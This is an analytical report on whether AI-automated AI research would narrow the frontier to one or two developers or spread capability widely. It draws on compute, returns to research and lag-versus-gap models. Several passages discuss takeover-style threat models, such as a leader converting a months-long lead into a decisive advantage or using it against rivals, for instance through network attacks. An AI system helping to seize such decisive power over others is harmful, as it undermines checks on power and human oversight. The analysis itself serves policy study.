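# Whether AI-automated research would concentrate frontier AI development or spread it to many developers

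## The two predictions and what each one counts

AI research automation means using AI systems to develop AI, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. The companies that build the largest AI models already give much of this work to the models, and some aim to hand over nearly all of it. People disagree about how this will change the number of frontier developers. The frontier is the highest level of capability that anyone has reached at a given date, and a frontier developer is an organisation able to build a system at or near that level. One prediction is that the leading company's advantage will compound until only one or two developers are left at the frontier. The other is that copying, freely published models and falling costs will bring many more developers up to the frontier or close behind it.

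### How much of the research AI systems now do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It counts any use of AI at any stage as automation, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that carry out the whole sequence. By this broad definition, every large AI company has automated some of its research, so the more interesting question is how much.

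Coding went over first. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, against low single digits in January 2025. Writing code is only part of the job, though. A broader measure is the share of all research and development work that Claude "leads", which Anthropic put at 26% for August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. To lead, here, is to complete the work with only high-level human supervision. The share had been about 1% in March, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

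OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that, directed by people, can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every workday of human labour. Staff still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's target date for its next goal, an automated AI researcher, is March 2028.

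None of this measures speed, because a company can automate a quarter of its work and go no faster if the other three quarters limit its pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's separate test for speed. The company meets it when capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation is a plausible cause.

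For most of 2026 Anthropic said it had seen no such doubling. In April it estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models) argues that this greatly overstates the gain needed. Ten times a fourfold gain is fortyfold, and the post's guess is that speeding up the researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough. Anthropic's August risk report still placed its models below the threshold, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors).

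Later evidence has weakened that position. On 5 November, the testing organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. METR's best guess is that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's own benchmark index, taken alone, gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. In the week of the report, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic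 has already met it.

The doubling is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80%. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may overstate the models' abilities, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's researchers also use the models mainly as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions do not yet drive the work. *Our latest work*, the publications page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a November test of six leading models on the group's own office tasks. None of them met the group's standard for an employee. The fairest reading seems to be that the speed-up is real but of uncertain size, and this evidence covers only one company. Choosing between the two predictions depends on whether rivals have sped up by as much, and OpenAI's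 counts of agents and experiments do not show how much faster its research has become.

### Compounding and spreading

The first prediction rests on a feedback loop in which better models do better research, which produces still better models. The leader has the best model first, and companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported from an expert workshop in July 2025. The leader's automated researchers can therefore be a step ahead of any that a rival can rent or copy. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once models reach expert level, a single frontier developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. How far the loop goes depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. Under full automation,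 software progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, holds its pace if *r* equals 1, and slows if *r* is below 1. If *r* stays above 1 for long enough, a lead of a few months could grow into a capability gap that no follower can close by effort alone.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, co-wrote that paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. It is more about states than companies, and describes how a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Applied to developers, the same reasoning leaves one or two at the frontier. The paper claims that this kind of outcome is possible and grave enough to prepare for, not that it will happen. Participants in CSET's workshop reached no consensus even on whether progress would accelerate or level off.

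The second prediction rests on diffusion, the passage of capability or knowledge from leader to followers by any route, including copying, purchase, staff moves and theft. A follower can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can also start from an open-weights model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify. Algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of computation yields, also keeps rising, so a follower needs less computation than the leader did to reach the same level. The best argument for spreading is that the feedback loop also helps followers. If models do the research, a follower that rents or downloads a model nearly as good as the leader's gains a research workforce without paying for the discoveries that went into making the model.

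Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from a similar picture in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he reasons about "a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which relays the essay, he says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Those gaps were estimated before full automation, so they cannot show that automation would preserve them. OpenAI holds part of the view that automation would spread development, namely that automated research can lower the cost of advanced AI for people worldwide. Chan, Winter and colleagues themselves accept that diffusion could help preserve checks on power, citing an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

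Both camps could cite the redactions in METR's report as evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up risks giving others a roadmap for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern implies that other developers could easily use the same methods, which supports the prediction that frontier development will spread. But Anthropic would maintain a lead by keeping those methods secret, if it can, which supports the prediction that development will concentrate.

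### Three counts, and two ways to measure a lead

Some of the disagreement is about the future and some of it is about what to count. There are at least three candidates:

- developers able to push the frontier forward;
- developers able to reach some fixed dangerous capability, for instance breaking into well-defended networks without human help;
- actors able to run a system with that capability once it exists, which takes a copy of the weights and enough hardware but no research staff and no training run.

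Two measures describe how far a follower is behind the leader. The calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability. The capability gap is the difference between their capabilities on the same day. When the leader improves at a steady pace, the gap equals that pace multiplied by the lag.

On an invented index of capability, a leader gains 10 points a year until it reaches 100 points on 1 January, then gains 20 points a year. Three followers, A, B and C, repeat its progress, each after a fixed lag.

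| Developer | Calendar lag | Gap on 1 January | Gap one year later | Date of reaching 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | none | 0 | 0 | 1 January |
| A | 3 months | 2.5 | 5 | 1 April |
| B | 6 months | 5 | 10 | 1 July |
| C | 12 months | 10 | 20 | 1 January of the next year |

Each follower is still the same amount of time behind the leader, but every gap in points has doubled. If "at or near the frontier" means within 6 points of the leader, and the dangerous level is 100 points, the number of frontier developers falls over the year from three (the leader, A and B) to two, while the number of developers that have reached the dangerous level rises from one to four. The first count fell because the leader sped up. The second would have grown anyway, because the followers were already on their way to 100 points. If C then publishes its weights, the third count grows from a handful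 of companies to everyone with suitable hardware.

The example assumes specific lags, but the two camps disagree about how long the lags would be. If compounding is strong, C's lag might grow from twelve months to thirty. That would slow the second count without reversing it, since a developer that has reached 100 points usually keeps that capability. The count would stop growing only if the leader or its government used the lead to hold others back, for example by denying them chips or by force. Lags can also shrink. If follower B doubles its pace on the same day as the leader, its gap stays at 5 points and its lag soon falls to three months.

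None of the three counts measures concentration of control within each developer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automation could leave fewer people in control of AI development because companies would need fewer human researchers. This could happen whether there are two developers or fifty.

### Who leads and who follows at the end of 2026

Three companies have a good claim to be at the frontier as of early December 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's capabilities index. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and says the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. The main American followers are Meta and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models. SpaceX also owns the world's largest AI data centre, so developers can trail the frontier for reasons other than a shortage of chips. The main Chinese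 followers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Xiaomi, all of which have released open-weight models.

A list like this relies on released models, and the companies' internal models may rank differently. Rodriguez reports that METR's evidence included test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the initial training of its next one from November to January to improve security and alignment. Its public models could therefore fall in the rankings while its internal models keep the same rank.

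### Why an international rule needs the number

An agreement between states has to bind particular organisations, and the number of organisations affects nearly every part of its design. If there are two developers in two countries, their governments can negotiate directly and inspectors can visit every relevant site. With thirty developers in fifteen countries, the parties must first find them all, and a single developer outside the agreement can undo the effect of the others' restraint. Once thousands of people hold a copy of a model's weights, a duty placed on developers comes too late to restrict that model. The number of developers covered also depends on the coverage trigger, which is the test for whether a rule applies to a given developer or model. The test might use revenue, measured capability, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train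 a model. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest stronger reporting duties for companies whose systems are either at the frontier of AI research capability or above some fixed threshold of it. In the invented example, a rule for companies at the frontier would cover two developers at the end of the year, and a rule with a fixed threshold of 100 points would cover four.

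## How a lead grows when AI does the research

The prediction that frontier development will concentrate rests on the feedback loop between AI models and AI research. Most of the economic work on this loop is about how much it speeds up progress, which is a separate question from whether it leaves a follower further behind.

### The loop step by step

Once a developer has a model as good as its own researchers, it can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that there could be millions, by dividing the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that one company's chips can generate in a day by the number that a day's research takes. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or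 between 2 million and 200 million if the figure for a day's work is off by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost about as much to run as today's models.

The automated researchers then look for better algorithms, training data, code and working methods. Some discoveries let the same chips run more copies of the model, and others make the next model capable of work that only people could do before. In both cases the research workforce grows without new chips or employees. The company can also use the improved model almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture. At the present rate of efficiency gains, Chan and colleagues expect a fully automated workforce to grow a hundredfold in months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

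Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard equations treat more researchers as interchangeable with better ones. They imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, which is research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model, an intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest of the research, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

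### How fast the loop could go

New ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and this counteracts the loop. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Tadepalli's data, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07. The threshold is 1 because, under full automation, efficiency gains supply the extra research effort, so above 1 each doubling of effort produces more than enough efficiency to supply the next.

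Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. The estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in each branch with the number of people publishing papers in it. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and from 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7 for the other two branches. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

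The paper uses these estimates to calculate an illustrative speed-up. Let A stand for software quality and E for effective research labour, and let progress follow dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β), where λ describes how much extra researchers add at any one time and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises whenever *r* = λ/β is above 1. Averaged over the three branches, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

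With the same numbers, all the later doublings together take only about two more months, however many there are, so the equation gives infinite software quality at around month 19. Chan and colleagues say that real constraints make this impossible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) identifies one such constraint, the time needed to go once round the loop, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite at a fixed date, however large the improvement in each generation.

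The value of λ also looks high. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast, whereas Tadepalli and Ord both describe models that cap λ at 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The size of *r* matters much more. Putting Tadepalli's 1.07 into the same equation, with β unchanged, stretches the wait to about seven years, and software would have to double 47 times on the way, an improvement of more than a hundred trillion times. It would surely hit some limit first. (Neither paper makes these comparisons, which only change the inputs to Chan and colleagues' formula.)

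The estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, so *r* could be lower if computing power stood still. But most of the estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. Tadepalli tried to allow for this kind of uncertainty by drawing 200,000 combinations of inputs from the published ranges. Both of his conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading that as a probability, and his model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments and training. His more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether *r* is above or below 1.

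Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues list. Another is a shortage of computing power or data. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion, but it is unclear whether they must grow that much. Internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, although models can generate their own practice material in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. A few hard-to-automate tasks could also delay the rest, and there is almost no data on which tasks those would be. Finally, some steps take a long time whoever does them, such as a frontier training run, which can last three months or more.

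### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

These speed-up estimates all assume full or nearly full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. Their test is whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or computing power. They divide the loop into three links and multiply the strengths of the links. The loop passes the test if the product exceeds 1.

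Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the link from the first to the second has a strength of about 1. The link from efficiency to capability is about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index for each 1% gain in efficiency. There is almost no evidence on the link from capability back to research effort. For the product of these three links to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research output by at least 15%.

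The paper roughly estimates the actual figure from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude. This gain works out to about 9% per point when spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The paper considers even this too high, since people tend to overstate such gains. On this evidence, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

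However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only a fifth, the last eight would have added about 15% each, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect has been growing. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace by October does not contradict the paper, because a loop below the threshold still speeds up research. But the acceleration would fade if staff and computing power stopped growing.

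An acceleration could also stall. AI systems may be good at improving only some parts of the software, and the paper shows how the other parts would then limit the whole. If two processes each take half the computing time, removing one only doubles the overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. The models may also get much better at tasks with easily checked answers, including many parts of AI research, without improving as much at the broader work that other industries need.

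Another limit is how much research anyone can usefully do at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the standard models allow any speed of progress, given enough researchers. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, often over several rounds. In AI research, too, parts of each experiment must wait for earlier parts to finish, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and combine their results. Copies of one model also tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly under a hundred Einsteins than under one Einstein working alongside one Bohr.

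The outcome in Trammell's model depends on how fast the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the pace once and causes no further acceleration. Nobody has measured which case is closest to reality. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI researchers take over from people, because they can share code and results without years of training, but he doubts the gain would be unlimited.

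### What the loop does to a follower

The estimates so far describe a single developer. The calculations below add a second developer to the papers' equations and do not appear in any of the papers.

Ord writes the loop in a general form, dA/dt = f(A), in which the rate of progress depends only on A, the current level of the software. The time it takes to get from one level to another is then the integral of 1/f(A) between them. Suppose two developers have the same f and one is four months behind. The follower takes exactly as long as the leader did to get from each level to the next, so it always reaches each level four months after the leader. This is true whether f produces an explosion, steady growth or a gradual slowdown.

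The capability gap depends on how much the leader achieves in those four months. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, so a leader four months ahead gets 3^(1/3), or about 1.4 times, as much out of each chip. If the pace rises tenfold and stays there for four months, the factor becomes 3^(10/3), or about 39. With equal computing power, and using the paper's rate to convert efficiency into points on Epoch AI's index, the gap grows from about 2.4 points to about 24. That would be about 1.5 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, if the conversion holds over such a long stretch. The starting pace also matters. The highest estimate the paper cites is a tenfold efficiency gain each year, which would make the two factors 2.2 and about 2,150.

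The table uses the gradual acceleration in Chan and colleagues' equation, rather than the simpler assumption of a sudden jump to ten times the pace. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. The leader fully automates its research at month 0 and the follower at month 4.

| Months since the leader's full automation | Follower's calendar lag | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's, if *r* is about 1.4 | The same, if *r* is 1.07 |
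|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 | 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 | 4 months | 3.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 17 | 4 months | 17 times | 2.0 times |

With *r* at about 1.4, the gap widens mostly in the last few months, when the equation is least reliable. With *r* at 1.07, the gap hardly changes. If *r* were below 1, growth would slow and the proportional gap would shrink, though the follower would still be four months behind.

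The equation leaves out growth from outside the loop, such as a growing supply of chips. Adding R(t), research capacity that grows equally for everyone, gives dA/dt = f(A) × R(t). The follower is now behind by a fixed amount of research, which takes less time to do as capacity grows. Suppose that the lag starts at six months, and that R starts at 1 unit of research a year and doubles every year. The leader did about 0.42 units in the six months before the start. A year later, with twice the capacity, the leader has done its latest 0.42 units in about 2.7 months, which is the new lag. After two years the lag is about 1.3 months. If R tripled each year, which is how fast Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has been growing, the lag would be about 1.7 months after one year.

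The capability gap may not shrink even though the lag does. If efficiency would grow exponentially at constant capacity, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's stays the same, because the lag shrinks by the same factor as the pace rises. A loop with *r* above 1 would still widen the gap.

Compounding alone widens the capability gap but doesn't change the lag, meaning how many months the follower is behind. The lag grows only if the leader has more inputs than the follower or if something cuts the follower off from what it needs. For example, a follower with half the leader's research capacity would take two years to repeat the leader's next year of progress, so a six-month lag would grow to eighteen months.

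One objection is that the loop should also include money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens within individual companies. Adding revenue and chips to the equations would leave the lag unchanged if each developer's income depended only on its own models. But developers compete for the same customers and investors, and a company that is ahead may win a larger share of both. It can then buy more computing power than its rivals, so compounding can lengthen the lag.

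The assumption that both developers have the same f may also be wrong. A company that learned to coordinate a million AI researchers, and kept its methods secret, would advance faster than a rival with as many chips. Human staff have often taken such methods to competitors, but AI researchers, as Trammell observes, will presumably not leave to start a rival company. But if no one can coordinate that many researchers, a leader's extra chips help it less, because it cannot use all the additional labour.

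### Whether a short lead can become a lasting one

Amodei made the best-known version of this argument in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American frontier models in some respects, and at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that this made American controls on chip exports more important. If China could not get millions of chips, he writes in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. He says it is unclear whether that situation would last, but thinks it possible that, because AI systems can help to make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

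His argument holds up arithmetically only because it starts from unequal access to chips. The chip shortage lengthens China's lag, and the loop then makes each month of lag amount to a larger gap in capability. If China had as many chips as the United States and could do research equally well, the same loop would widen America's capability lead for a while, but China would be no further behind in time than before. His reasoning therefore does not apply to two American companies that can buy similar numbers of chips, unless one can outspend the other.

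The research organisation Forethought has done much of the work on how large the gap could become. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it. It concludes that the first systems able to automate AI research fully could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both figures are guesses informed by a model. If three years of progress took one year at an even pace, a four-month lead would be worth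 a year of progress at the old speed. If ten years of progress took one year, the same lead would be worth more than three years.

Ord expects a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The calculation for two developers supports a wider gap if *r* is well above 1, but not a permanent lead. Davidson and Houlden ask how much progress would happen before the explosion fizzled out, and Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. If the leader levels off at month 17, an identical follower reaches the same level at month 21.

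To make a four-month lead last, the leader would therefore have to use it against its rivals before they caught up. Whether four months is long enough depends on how quickly better software gives a developer power over others. An attack on computer networks might take very little time. Building weapons and factories takes longer. Chan and colleagues caution that even superhuman AI systems may not speed up technology in general by much, because physical experiments and new supply chains still take time.

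## Computing power as the input followers cannot copy

Compounding progress alone keeps a follower the same number of months behind, so a growing lead must have another cause, most plausibly unequal inputs. Good algorithms spread because any number of developers can use the same one, but a chip can do only one developer's work at a time, and a developer that wants more chips has to buy, rent or smuggle them.

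### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

An AI developer uses chips to serve customers, train the models it releases, run experiments and, increasingly, run the models that do its research. Experiments used most of the research computing before coding agents became common. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, which include any training that did not directly shape a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

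Automated research is taking a growing share of developers' computing power. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Developers do not publish how large that share is.

While people do the research, a developer with few chips can make up some of the difference by hiring more researchers. Full automation removes that option because AI researchers run on chips. The workforce then grows only through more efficient software or more chips, as in Tadepalli's model. If two developers have equally good software, the one with ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and still give each of them as many experiments as the other developer can.

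Extra AI researchers are useful only if they keep finding improvements, and on present evidence they soon stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The evidence is weak because the agents' curve comes from a single run, but it suggests that a rich developer cannot yet turn spare chips into proportionally more research.

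### Whether research labour can replace experiments

How much a shortage of chips hurts depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher might pick out the two experiments worth running from a list of twenty, but every promising idea may still need a large and expensive test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compiled staff numbers, wages, computing prices and training compute for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations.

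They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, in a formula where research effort F depends on research computing K and labour L:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing computing. If σ is below 1, research requires both, and if it is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra computing. A laboratory that keeps its costs down will use more computing per employee as computing gets cheaper relative to wages, and the size of that response gives an estimate of σ.

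The baseline model counts raw computing and estimates σ at 2.58, which means labour is a good replacement for chips. The other model counts the frontier experiments a laboratory could afford, meaning experiments near the size of its largest training run. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. This model estimates σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero means labour can hardly replace experiments.

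The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what an experiment has to be, not because of sampling error. With the larger of the standard errors the paper reports, the 95% intervals are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the baseline model and −0.9 to 0.7 for the frontier-experiments model, so they fall on opposite sides of 1.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction does not matter, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. They warn that the frontier-experiments estimate could be "badly wrong", because their assumption holds the number of such experiments constant. The baseline result is fragile too, because σ drops to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it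 is on the other side of the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could give research teams random amounts of labour and computing, or at least ask managers how much faster their research would go with twice as much of either.

The table puts these estimates into the formula for a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips. It gives the two inputs equal weight and assumes that both developers have equally good software and run experiments of the same size. (The paper does not make this calculation.)

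| Value of σ | Research effort relative to the leader's, if people do the research and staff numbers are equal | The same, if AI does all the research on each developer's own chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (baseline) | 46% | 10% |
| 0.89 (different computing prices) | 29% | 10% |
| Close to 0 (frontier experiments) | 10% | 10% |

If the baseline model is right, a follower with few chips and a full staff can do nearly half as much research as the leader today. Automation removes the benefit of a full staff, because the follower then has a tenth of the leader's researchers as well as a tenth of its experiments. If the frontier-experiments model is right, the follower already does only 10% as much research as the leader, and automation changes little. The follower could run as many experiments as the leader by training models a tenth of the size, but it would then no longer be competing at the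 frontier.

### Gains that grow with scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results hold at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested how much less computing newer training methods need than older ones to reach the same performance, and whether the saving depends on scale. Most of the changes it tested reduced the computing needed by the same factor at every scale tested, and all of those changes together reduced it less than tenfold.

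The large exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the type behind nearly all of today's language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At 2023 training budgets, the extrapolated saving from switching to an early form of the Transformer is 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data, also helps more at large scale and saves another factor of 3.7. Together, the two account for 88% of the progress the paper reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale. In total, better algorithms made training about 3,360 times more efficient for a developer at the 2023 frontier, and perhaps 20 times more efficient for one training with 10^16 FLOP.

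Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers have gained more from algorithmic progress than smaller ones. Calculated from their growth rates, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in computing. Extra computing therefore yields larger gains than it did with older methods, and a shortage of it is a greater disadvantage. However, this does not give today's leader a further bonus over a follower that also uses Transformers.

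The finding also matters for who will make the next discovery. A method that helps mainly at large scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test, and a developer that cannot afford the large test may discard it. Automated researchers might become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, which would help followers most, but these researchers would have to learn to recognise methods that help mainly at large scale.

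The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while current models can have trillions, so the 2023 figures are long extrapolations. Those figures are also sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), which has since become a large part of training.

### Developers ten times apart

The tenfold gap in the table is realistic. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. A poorer developer can try to make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of their models, but only the first could take it past the leaders.

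Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers will invent faster than richer ones, because they can run fewer experiments, gain less from some inventions that are worth more at larger training scales, and pay researchers less. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one after allowing for living costs. The Transformer, scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with computing) and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. But Epoch AI accepts that the inventors may not have needed so much computing to come up with these ideas, so this record is weaker evidence than it looks.

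Copying is easier than inventing, and sometimes fast. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, with little public information about how it worked. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially those that publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated the cost of finding methods that work. Training on a leader's outputs probably shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it.

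Epoch AI concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power probably cannot compete at the frontier, though it says the evidence is limited. It also expects automation to put developers with less computing power further behind, because those with more can run more copies of the best models on research. The capability gap could then widen even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

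### Who has the chips

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies, SpaceX and everyone else owned the remaining 29%. Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and around three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

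However, the companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on other companies' data centres, and Google, according to Epoch AI, divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing is growing faster than the world total, and the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years. Meta and SpaceX have plenty of chips but still trail the leading developers, and Epoch AI thinks the computing that went into Grok 3 and Grok 4 was probably used inefficiently.

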